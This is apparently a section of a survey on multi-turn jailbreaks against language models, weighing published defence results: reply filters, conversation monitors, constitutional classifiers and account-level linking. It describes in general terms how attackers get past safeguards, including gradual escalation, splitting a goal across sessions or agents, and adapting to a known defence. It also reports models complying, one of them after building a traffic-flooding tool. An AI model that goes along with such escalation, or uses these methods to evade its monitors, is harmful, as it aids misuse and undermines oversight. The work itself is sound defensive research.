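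Li and colleagues tested whether newer defences could withstand people who adapt over a conversation. They recruited experienced red-teamers to attempt 240 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each person had up to 30 minutes per request and could hold a conversation of any length. If the first person failed to get a complete answer, one or two others might try. An attack counted only if the attacker, a human reviewer and GPT-4o all judged it successful.

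All four defences were modifications of Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

- *RR*, also known as circuit breakers, changes the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content, so that the reply often turns into gibberish.
- *LAT* trains the model to behave safely even when someone disturbs its activations.
- *DERTA* trains the model to break off and refuse partway through a harmful reply.
- *CYGNET* is a commercial model that also uses circuit breakers.

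For comparison, Li and colleagues ran six automated single-message attacks. In the column for any of the six, a request counts as a success if at least one attack worked.

| Defence | Best automated attack | Any of the six | Human attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4% | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 5.8% | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 35.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% | 0% | 70.4% |

(The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who tested fewer of these attacks and may have used a different system prompt.)

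Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. According to the abstract, people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit attack success rates in automated tests. This is fair for LAT and, with the caveat about its automated results, for CYGNET. It doesn't fit RR, where people succeeded about half the time, or DERTA, which did badly against the automated attacks too.

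We can't attribute the gap to conversation alone, because the human attackers also differed from the automated ones in skill, time and freedom to send as many messages as they liked. About 92% of their successes took more than one turn, but nobody tested how well the same people would have done with single messages. Li and colleagues suggest that experiment and advise against a one-to-one comparison. Ha and colleagues later turned the same 537 successful conversations into single messages, which worked about as often on other models.

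The results show that a low success rate for automated single-message attacks is weak evidence of safety. CYGNET did better than RR in the automated tests but worse against human attackers.

### Later tests of circuit breakers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the RR model in 2025 with automated Crescendo attacks. They chose ten harmful goals and allowed up to ten turns and ten backtracks. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original Llama model. In the developers' tests of RR, unfamiliar single-message attacks had succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. Automated escalation therefore worked about as well as human attackers did, which makes human ingenuity a less likely explanation for the gap.

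*D-Judge* (2026) reports better results for circuit breakers. Five multi-turn attacks on the circuit-breaker version of the same Llama model had success rates between 12.9% and 23.4%, with an average of 17.0% and a rate of 18.9% for Crescendo. The two studies used different harmful requests, and differences in judge or budget may also have affected the results. MT-JailBench showed that the choice of judge and budget alone can change an attack's success rate by more than the gap between 18.9% and 54.2%. Circuit breakers probably give some protection against escalation, but less than the single-message results suggested.

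*D-Judge* also proposes a defence meant to stop attackers from adapting. It rewrites replies to disrupt the judge scores that guide an automated attacker's next message, while preserving the replies' meaning. This reduced the average attack success rate to 10.7% alone and 3.0% with circuit breakers. It would probably work less well against a person, who can read the reply and see how close it is to what they want.

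Song and colleagues tested two other recent defences on the scripted conversations in MultiBreak. One reduced the attack success rate from 71.0% to 19.4% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 62.1% to 24.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. The other reduced the rate on Llama-3.1-8B to 18.1%. These are large reductions, but a fixed script can't adapt when a defence blocks it.

### When checking the reply is enough

Li and colleagues deliberately left separate filters out of their 2024 study, so it doesn't show that a filter on the replies would have failed. Such a filter might have worked. Escalation changes what the model will write, but the earlier conversation doesn't affect a filter that checks only the reply.

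Let $Y^*$ be the set of replies that meet the attacker's target, and $B$ the set of replies that the filter blocks. If

$$Y^*\subseteq B,$$

then no conversation can get the target to the user, however long it is or however skilfully the attacker conducts it. The history $H$ affects how often the model writes a reply from $Y^*$, but has no effect on whether the filter blocks it.

Research on multi-turn attacks offers some support for this. *JailMeter* (2026) notes that such studies generally judge success by the model's final reply. If a judge can recognise success from that reply, a filter could in principle do so too. In their 2026 survey of multi-turn attacks, Li and colleagues call safeguards that look at one turn "structurally insufficient". That is too strong for attacks whose whole result appears in one reply. In the survey's own model of the simplest attacks, the judge scores only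 the latest reply.

The 2024 study of human attackers also allows a rough estimate of how well a reply filter could work. GPT-4o checked every reply in the conversations that human reviewers had approved as successful attacks, and for RR it agreed with the reviewers in 88.4% of cases. The published success rate of 51.7% counts only those cases, so the reviewers must have approved attacks on about 58% of requests. A filter that blocked everything GPT-4o recognised would have left successful attacks on about 7% of requests. The same calculation gives about 10% for LAT, 5% for DERTA and 7% for CYGNET.

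A deployed filter would probably do worse than GPT-4o, because it has to recognise every kind of unwanted reply, whereas GPT-4o was told which harmful request to check for. The attackers also couldn't adapt to GPT-4o, because it checked their work only afterwards. With a filter in place, they would have seen which replies it blocked and tried again. If a filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each harmful reply, at least one of ten gets through 65% of the time. Ending the conversation after a blocked reply slows retries. CYGNET's chat window does this, but its API didn't, and attackers who continued after the circuit breaker had fired succeeded on another 7.1% of requests.

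Making the filter stricter reduces misses but blocks more harmless replies. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will block about eleven harmless replies for every harmful one. Real safeguards can wrongly flag far more than 1%. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) tested NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding filters to chat models, and found that versions running on GPT-4 flagged 96.1% of completely harmless multi-turn prompts. Defences inside the model can also disrupt harmless conversations. One red-teamer in the 2024 study complained that the RR model could produce gibberish when asked what doctors do.

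The argument for reply filters is strongest when the target is a particular slogan or a complete set of dangerous instructions. An operator can block a slogan by matching its text, although this also blocks replies that quote the slogan to criticise it. Instructions vary more in wording, but a reader can usually recognise them without seeing the conversation.

A plain "yes" is different because whether it belongs to $Y^*$ depends on the question. A filter that checks only the reply has to block every "yes" or none. The same is true of "the second one" when the user has just listed several options. The replies about the kettle and the one-dollar car are intermediate cases. They may be clear enough on their own, but the filter needs information about whose products the bot is supposed to sell and what prices it may offer.

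Reply filters also fail when an attacker splits a goal across sessions, because no single reply contains the target. To stop someone from assembling a harmful program this way, a filter would have to block the individual parts, which may be ordinary functions that programmers often ask for.

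## Defences that follow the whole conversation

A filter that checks only the reply can't determine what a plain "yes" agrees to, and one that checks each message separately misses a request spread over ten messages. Developers can have a safeguard check more of the conversation, but it then has to recognise an attack among many harmless turns and act before the user gets the output they want.

### How much a safeguard covers

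Li and colleagues distinguish three *observation scopes* in their survey of multi-turn attacks. A turn-level safeguard inspects the current message or reply, a session-level safeguard inspects the full history of one conversation, and a cross-session safeguard links several conversations and analyses them together.

| Scope | What it can in principle detect | In the kettle example |
|---|---|---|
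| One turn | Plain requests, known triggers, replies that are unacceptable on their own | The bot names the rival's kettle as the best buy |
| One session | Escalation, replies whose meaning depends on earlier turns | The user moves from features to a ranking to a comparison |
| Linked sessions | Goals split across conversations, coordinated searches | The user gets the ranking in one conversation and the comparison in another |

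Li and colleagues put branching attacks in the last row because detecting the attacker's search requires comparing the branches. However, the branch that succeeds is an ordinary escalating conversation, which a session-level safeguard could catch. Only splitting strictly requires a safeguard that links sessions.

A wider scope also raises the question of when to act. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out long tasks, gives an example in which a flag at message 1 would come far too early and disrupt legitimate work. A flag at message 25 or 68 is useful, but by message 71 the harm is complete. The benchmark therefore credits a flag anywhere within an interval.

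### Training on conversations

Refusal training on single requests is a poor guide to how a model will behave after a long conversation, so developers can add conversations to the training data. He and colleagues reused the turn-by-turn credits from their attack research to pick out the turns that had contributed most to successful attacks, then wrote safer replies for those turns as well as for the final harmful request. Including the earlier turns lowered the success rate of both multi-turn and single-message attacks further than training on final turns alone.

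In the kettle example, this would mean teaching the bot to handle the comparison differently as well as to withhold the recommendation. But honest customers ask for comparisons too. In tests by He and colleagues, their model kept its general abilities, but accuracy on such tests doesn't show whether a model has become evasive about ordinary questions.

Extra training may also do little more than raise the number of attempts an attacker needs. When X-Teaming could try enough plans, it still succeeded on nearly every request against a model with such training.

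Another option is to train a separate moderator model and leave the chat model unchanged. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) trains one on human-annotated conversations. The moderator looks for hidden intent and warns the chat model, which still writes the reply. This reduced attack success by 51.2%. If that is a relative reduction, attacks still succeeded almost half as often as before.

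### Stopping at the right turn

A monitor can also sit between the model and the user. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built one called TurnGate. At each turn the chat model drafts a reply, and TurnGate reads the history, the new message and the draft. It then passes the draft to the user or blocks it.

Suppose a museum's chatbot must not reveal where the prize in a treasure hunt is. A visitor learns the floor at turn 2, the room at turn 4 and the cabinet at turn 6. Only the last reply completes the secret. Shen and colleagues call this the closure turn, defined as

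$$t^*=\min\{t:\ \mathrm{Suff}(x_t,g)=1\},$$

where $g$ is the harmful goal, $x_t$ is everything up to and including the draft at turn $t$, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ is 1 if that information is enough to achieve the goal. If it is never enough, $t^*=\infty$. The closure turn depends on the replies as well as the questions, so if the chatbot answers vaguely at turn 6, the visitor still doesn't have the secret.

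Let $\eta$ be the turn at which the monitor first blocks. In a hostile conversation, a block is on time if $\eta=t^*$, early if $\eta<t^*$ and a miss if $\eta>t^*$. In a harmless conversation, any block is a false alarm. Training rewards TurnGate for blocking on time and for letting harmless turns through, and penalises the errors by different amounts. In one version of the scoring, a block at turn 3 with $t^*=6$ earns half credit.

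The relative costs determine how suspicious a monitor should be. In a simplified case with no early blocks, let $p$ be the probability that the current draft completes a harmful goal. Passing it has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking it $(1-p)\,c_{\text{false}}$, so the monitor should block when

$$p>\frac{c_{\text{false}}}{c_{\text{false}}+c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, that means blocking at anything above 10%.

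Shen and colleagues created 8,000 hostile and 8,000 harmless conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker produced the hostile ones, and the harmless ones use similar technical vocabulary, so a monitor can't succeed by reacting to jargon. They trained a small model, first on the correct decision for each turn and then by reinforcement learning. These are some of the results on conversations that it hadn't seen:

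| Monitor | Hostile: missed | Hostile: blocked early | Hostile: blocked on time | Harmless: never blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with messages and replies | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with the user's messages only | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 64.8% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% | 84.0% |
| TurnGate | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 83.4% |

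Llama Guard received the whole conversation and the draft reply but still missed nearly everything. A safeguard therefore needs training to recognise harm that builds up gradually, even when it receives the whole conversation.

Reinforcement learning cut the misses by about 20 percentage points. About 13 of those points became blocks before the right turn and 7 became blocks at the right turn, so TurnGate mostly learned to block sooner. Blocking early does little harm when the user is hostile, and TurnGate blocked almost no more harmless conversations than before.

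Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the draft reply. The argument is sound, since the museum's secret is safe as long as the chatbot stays vague, but the GPT-5.2 results don't demonstrate it. The version without the replies caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms. The two versions also used different prompts. Training the same monitor with and without the replies would be a better test.

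TurnGate blocked 16.6% of the harmless conversations, which would be too many for a product. But Shen and colleagues designed these conversations to resemble attacks, so the rate for ordinary users should be much lower.

TurnGate missed more attacks on subjects it had not trained on. It missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 20.8% when trained on cybersecurity. It missed 41.2% of chemistry attacks when trained only on cybersecurity, compared with 11.8% when trained on chemistry. The miss rate more than doubled in the first case and more than tripled in the second, although Shen and colleagues describe the loss as moderate.

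They also let an attacker interact with the protected model, reading its replies and trying another route after each block. The attacker succeeded 26% of the time with five attempts and just under 68% with 25, compared with about 77% with 25 attempts against the best competing monitor. Five independent sets of five attempts, each with a 26% chance of success, would give 78%, so repetition helped the attacker almost as much as if the sets had been independent.

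TurnGate's training normally accounts for how a decision affects the rest of the conversation. Wei and colleagues, who measured how much of an attack's history matters, also retrained it using only the reward for the current turn. This worked nearly as well once they had adjusted the threshold for blocking. A monitor may therefore need to read a long conversation but not to learn long-term strategy.

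### Carrying risk from turn to turn

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, avoid training altogether and prompt language models to make three judgements. The first is a risk rating $R_i$ from 1 to 5 for the current message. The second is whether the conversation as a whole is heading somewhere harmful, and the third is whether the chat model's latest reply could help with something harmful later. The risk score at turn $i$ is

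$$F_i=R_i+\left(1-\frac{R_i-1}{4}\right)\Omega_{i-1},\qquad \Omega_{i-1}=\sqrt{\alpha h_{i-1}^2+\beta r_{i-1}^2}.$$

Here $h_{i-1}$ and $r_{i-1}$ represent the previous turn's warnings about the history and the reply. Each is zero if there was no warning and a fixed positive number otherwise, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The system answers normally if the score is at most 2, gives a restricted answer if it is above 2 and at most 3.5, and refuses if it is higher. After one refusal, it refuses everything else in that conversation.

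Suppose two warnings together give $\Omega=2$. A message rated 3 would get a restricted answer in a fresh conversation, but after the two warnings its score is $3+0.5\times2=4$, and the system refuses. The history makes no difference to a message rated 5, because the system would refuse it anyway.

Scores that rise over three turns also incur a penalty. As Ma and colleagues print the rule, three equal scores count as a rise, so a conversation that stays equally mild would incur the penalty too.

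THRD cut X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench requests from 100% to 4.0% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 86.7% to 1.6% on Llama-3-8B, both small open models. It cut the success rate of Tempest, Zhou and Arel's branching attack, from about 84% on both models to 2.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.6% on Llama-3-8B. Two older defences that judge each turn separately also stopped most Tempest attacks, but X-Teaming still succeeded 63.5% of the time against one and 86.2% against the other on Qwen2.5-7B.

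THRD worked best when it used both the current message and the history. X-Teaming's success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 86.7% to 33.3% when THRD only rated single messages, to 25.4% when it used only the other two judgements, and to 1.6% when it used all three. Ma and colleagues also emphasise that THRD first refused at the second turn or later in over 70% of attacks, but this is weaker evidence for the value of history because the message it refused might have been suspicious on its own.

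THRD raised the refusal rate for harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from 9.6% to 12.4% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 16.0% to 18.8% on Llama-3-8B. The test used single requests, such as how to "kill" a computer process, so it doesn't show how often a long harmless conversation would end in permanent refusal. THRD also added about 15 to 22 seconds per turn on one graphics card, which would make a chat slow.

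### What false alarms cost

A small error rate per turn adds up over a conversation. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten turns is

$$1-0.995^{10}\approx4.9\%.$$

That is about one harmless conversation in twenty. Keeping it to 1% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per turn. In practice errors cluster. A chemistry student may set off the monitor repeatedly, while someone discussing recipes never does. Clustering reduces the number of conversations affected, but the errors keep falling on the same people.

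Attacks are also rare. Take a million conversations, of which 100 are hostile, and a monitor that catches 90% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It produces

$$0.01\times999{,}900=9{,}999$$

false alarms and 90 correct ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred points to an attacker. Catching all 100 would barely change that. Suspending every flagged account would punish about 111 innocent users for each guilty one, and having people review the flags would mean reading 10,089 private conversations to find 90 attacks.

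The operator can have a slower, more accurate classifier check flagged content again, as Anthropic does, so a flag doesn't have to lead to a punishment or even a refusal.

### Reading the exchange as it unfolds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains filters called Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. The first version checked the user's input and the model's output with separate classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computation and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. Later testing showed that attackers could still disguise harmful content so that neither classifier recognised it.

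*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*. It checks the user's message, then checks the reply in small batches as the model writes it, using the conversation as context. It can therefore identify what "yes" refers to, which a filter that reads only the reply cannot do.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the old pair. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this with a two-stage system, in which a classifier that needs less computation checks everything and passes about a tenth of the traffic to a better one. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that uses activations the chat model computes anyway. Anthropic reports that this version adds about 1% extra computation and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic.

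At a false alarm rate of 0.05%, the million conversations above would produce about 500 false alarms instead of 10,000, and about 15% of flags would be real attacks. However, Anthropic's figure is per query, so a conversation of ten independent queries would have a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

To test robustness, Anthropic had people look for universal jailbreaks, here meaning single strategies that work for most questions in a field. The test used eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

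| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Two stages with probes | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The counts are too small to rank the newer systems. Even the improvement from the first row to the second could be luck. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, less than half the old rate, which is harder to attribute to chance. But Anthropic changed the rewards and questions along the way, and the systems protected different Claude models.

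No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without probes, using automated tools and substantial effort.

These results are about weapons, so a classifier with that constitution won't stop a shop's bot from recommending a rival's kettle, although an operator could write a different constitution. The tests also counted how many questions a strategy could get the model to answer, and didn't measure gradual escalation separately.

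### Reasoning before replying

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them a chance to consider where a conversation is going. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) tested the Tempest attack on ten models from eight developers. The 1,000 harmful behaviours reported in the study are the same 100 requests put to each model. The attack pursued up to six branches per request, with up to five turns in each.

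The attack succeeded in 83.9% of the 1,000 tests. Its success rate was between 96% and 100% on six of the models. Two models from Moonshot AI have the same architecture and number of weights, but the attack succeeded on 97% of requests with Kimi K2 and 42% with Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before answering.

Reasoning may explain only part of the 55-point gap, which is too large to be chance over 100 requests. Young treats the two as one model with reasoning off and on, but also lists them as separate models. If Moonshot trained the second one further, that could explain some of its resistance. A cleaner test would switch reasoning on and off in a single model. Young also classes Cogito 2.1 as a reasoning model, and the attack succeeded on 96% of requests to it.

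Much of the weakness in the other models depended little on extended conversation. Successful attacks took an average of 1.6 turns on Kimi K2 and 1.0 on Mistral Large 3, which means that many worked with the opening message. On Kimi K2 Thinking, they took an average of 17.2 turns, counted across branches.

The success rates are probably a little high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks and also judged the replies. In a sample of 500 conversations, it flagged harm in 74 where Llama Guard flagged none, and the reverse happened in only 32.

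Young cites conflicting results from other research. In one study, attacks succeeded 35% of the time on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39% on its counterpart without reasoning, a much smaller difference than for Kimi K2. In another, an attack that exploited visible reasoning reduced refusals from 98% to below 2%. Whether reasoning helps or hurts evidently depends on the attack.

The benefit may also depend on what the model reasons about. *TRACE* (2026) trains a model to look for warning signs across the whole dialogue and weigh two competing hypotheses before choosing how to respond. Part of the reward depends on whether the reply fits the action labelled correct in the training data, so a model that recognises an attack but answers anyway can't get the full reward.

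### Goals split across sessions

None of these defences helps much if an attacker asks for each part of a goal in a new conversation. To detect that, an operator has to link sessions, most simply by account. *Account-level enforcement* means recording suspicious activity under each account and limiting or suspending the account when the record as a whole looks bad. It can also stop someone from retrying endlessly in new conversations, which a monitor limited to one session can't do.

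An attacker can easily break the links by opening several accounts, using several companies' models, or running one part of the task on a downloaded model that nobody monitors. Operators can look for shared payment details or network addresses, but people in the same office or family also share those.

Longer records also make coincidences more likely. Someone with 200 conversations has 1,313,400 possible sets of three, and a few of those may look suspicious together even if the person never had a plan.

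Linking sessions reduces every user's privacy, because the operator has to keep conversations, or at least summaries of them, and analyse them together. People ask chat models about their health, their marriages and their legal problems, often in separate conversations, and a combined record reveals more than any one of them. Storing only risk scores would reveal less, but it would also discard the details needed to recognise that three harmless-looking requests are parts of a harmful one. Linking is therefore easier to justify for preventing a few severe harms than for making sure a shop's chatbot recommends the shop's own products.

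Real attackers do split their tasks. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, based on logs left by attackers' AI coding tools. Talos found that attackers got around safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files. They used no sophisticated disguises and often simply claimed to have permission. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) adds the example of Hephaestus, a toolkit that divided attacks among more than a dozen AI agents, none of which had the full objective.

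In one Talos case, an attacker with little programming knowledge had a model build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool. Another attacker met resistance from one model and switched to an uncensored one. Account records at the first company could not have prevented that switch.

The report doesn't show how often splitting works. Talos could study only attackers who had left logs behind, and those who gave up after a few refusals probably left little of interest. The cases also involve coding tools that work with files, which make it easier for an attacker to reassemble the parts than an ordinary chat does.

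### How much protection current systems give

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes for the first and over seven hours for the second. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), citing the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, adds that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

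A comparison of two models is weak evidence of a trend, and Davies calls the measure rough. The team also needed only 10 minutes in one case because it already knew a public attack that worked. Still, seven hours of expert time is a real obstacle for most people.

Protection is uneven even within one model. Davies reports that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the latest models took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate investment, such as separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Young's results fit this, since the attack succeeded on every request against both a model with 12 billion weights and one with 675 billion. A company that wants to prevent an embarrassing screenshot should probably expect its protection to last closer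 to 10 minutes than to five hours.

By July 2026, some companies' models were much harder to jailbreak than others. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimated cost was under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

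Those figures don't isolate conversation. For that, Wei and colleagues have results from two attacks on 159 HarmBench requests, first with five turns and then with up to five more for the attacks that had failed:

| Model | X-Teaming, five turns | X-Teaming, up to ten | ActorBreaker, five turns | ActorBreaker, up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
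| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

The newer models resisted much better than Llama-3.3-70B, which dates from 2024. But even GPT-5.6 Luna complied with more than one request in five within ten turns of X-Teaming, and other ways of using the extra turns raised the rates further. An attacker who doesn't mind which of several harmful requests succeeds would not have to try for long.

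### Attackers who know the defence

A defence can score well because the attacks in the test were designed for models without it. Suppose a tester has 100 attack plans, and a new defence stops 98 of them completely but never stops the other two. The tester reports a success rate of 2%. An attacker who finds out which two work will use only those, and succeed every time. If $s(a,D)$ is the chance that attack $a$ succeeds against defence $D$, the test measures an average over a fixed set of attacks, whereas a well-informed attacker gets close to

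$$\max_a s(a,D).$$

Keeping the design secret helps only for a while, because attackers can learn a lot about it from which messages the system refuses. If the defence is published and built from open models, they can also run their own copy and practise on it without the operator noticing. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

The attacks on THRD adapted to the replies but were not designed to defeat THRD itself. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that attacks optimised against its prompts or scoring might do better, so the success rates of 0.2% to 4.0% are best read as results against attackers who had not prepared for THRD. Shen and colleagues came closer to a proper test by letting the attacker respond to TurnGate's blocks. However, the same kind of attacker had generated TurnGate's training data, which favours the defence, and TurnGate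 helped less against a different attacker.

Anthropic's bounty programme was more demanding, because people with an incentive to break that system spent over 1,700 hours trying. Its results still did not guarantee that the system would withstand experts with better tools. In February 2026, the month after Cunningham and colleagues published their paper, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

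If an attacker who is determined enough nearly always gets through, a success rate at one fixed budget is less informative than how much effort the first success takes. AISI measures that effort directly in hours, and FAR.AI in dollars. Both figures are upper limits on what an attacker needs, since a better method could take less time or money, and they go out of date as soon as someone publishes one.
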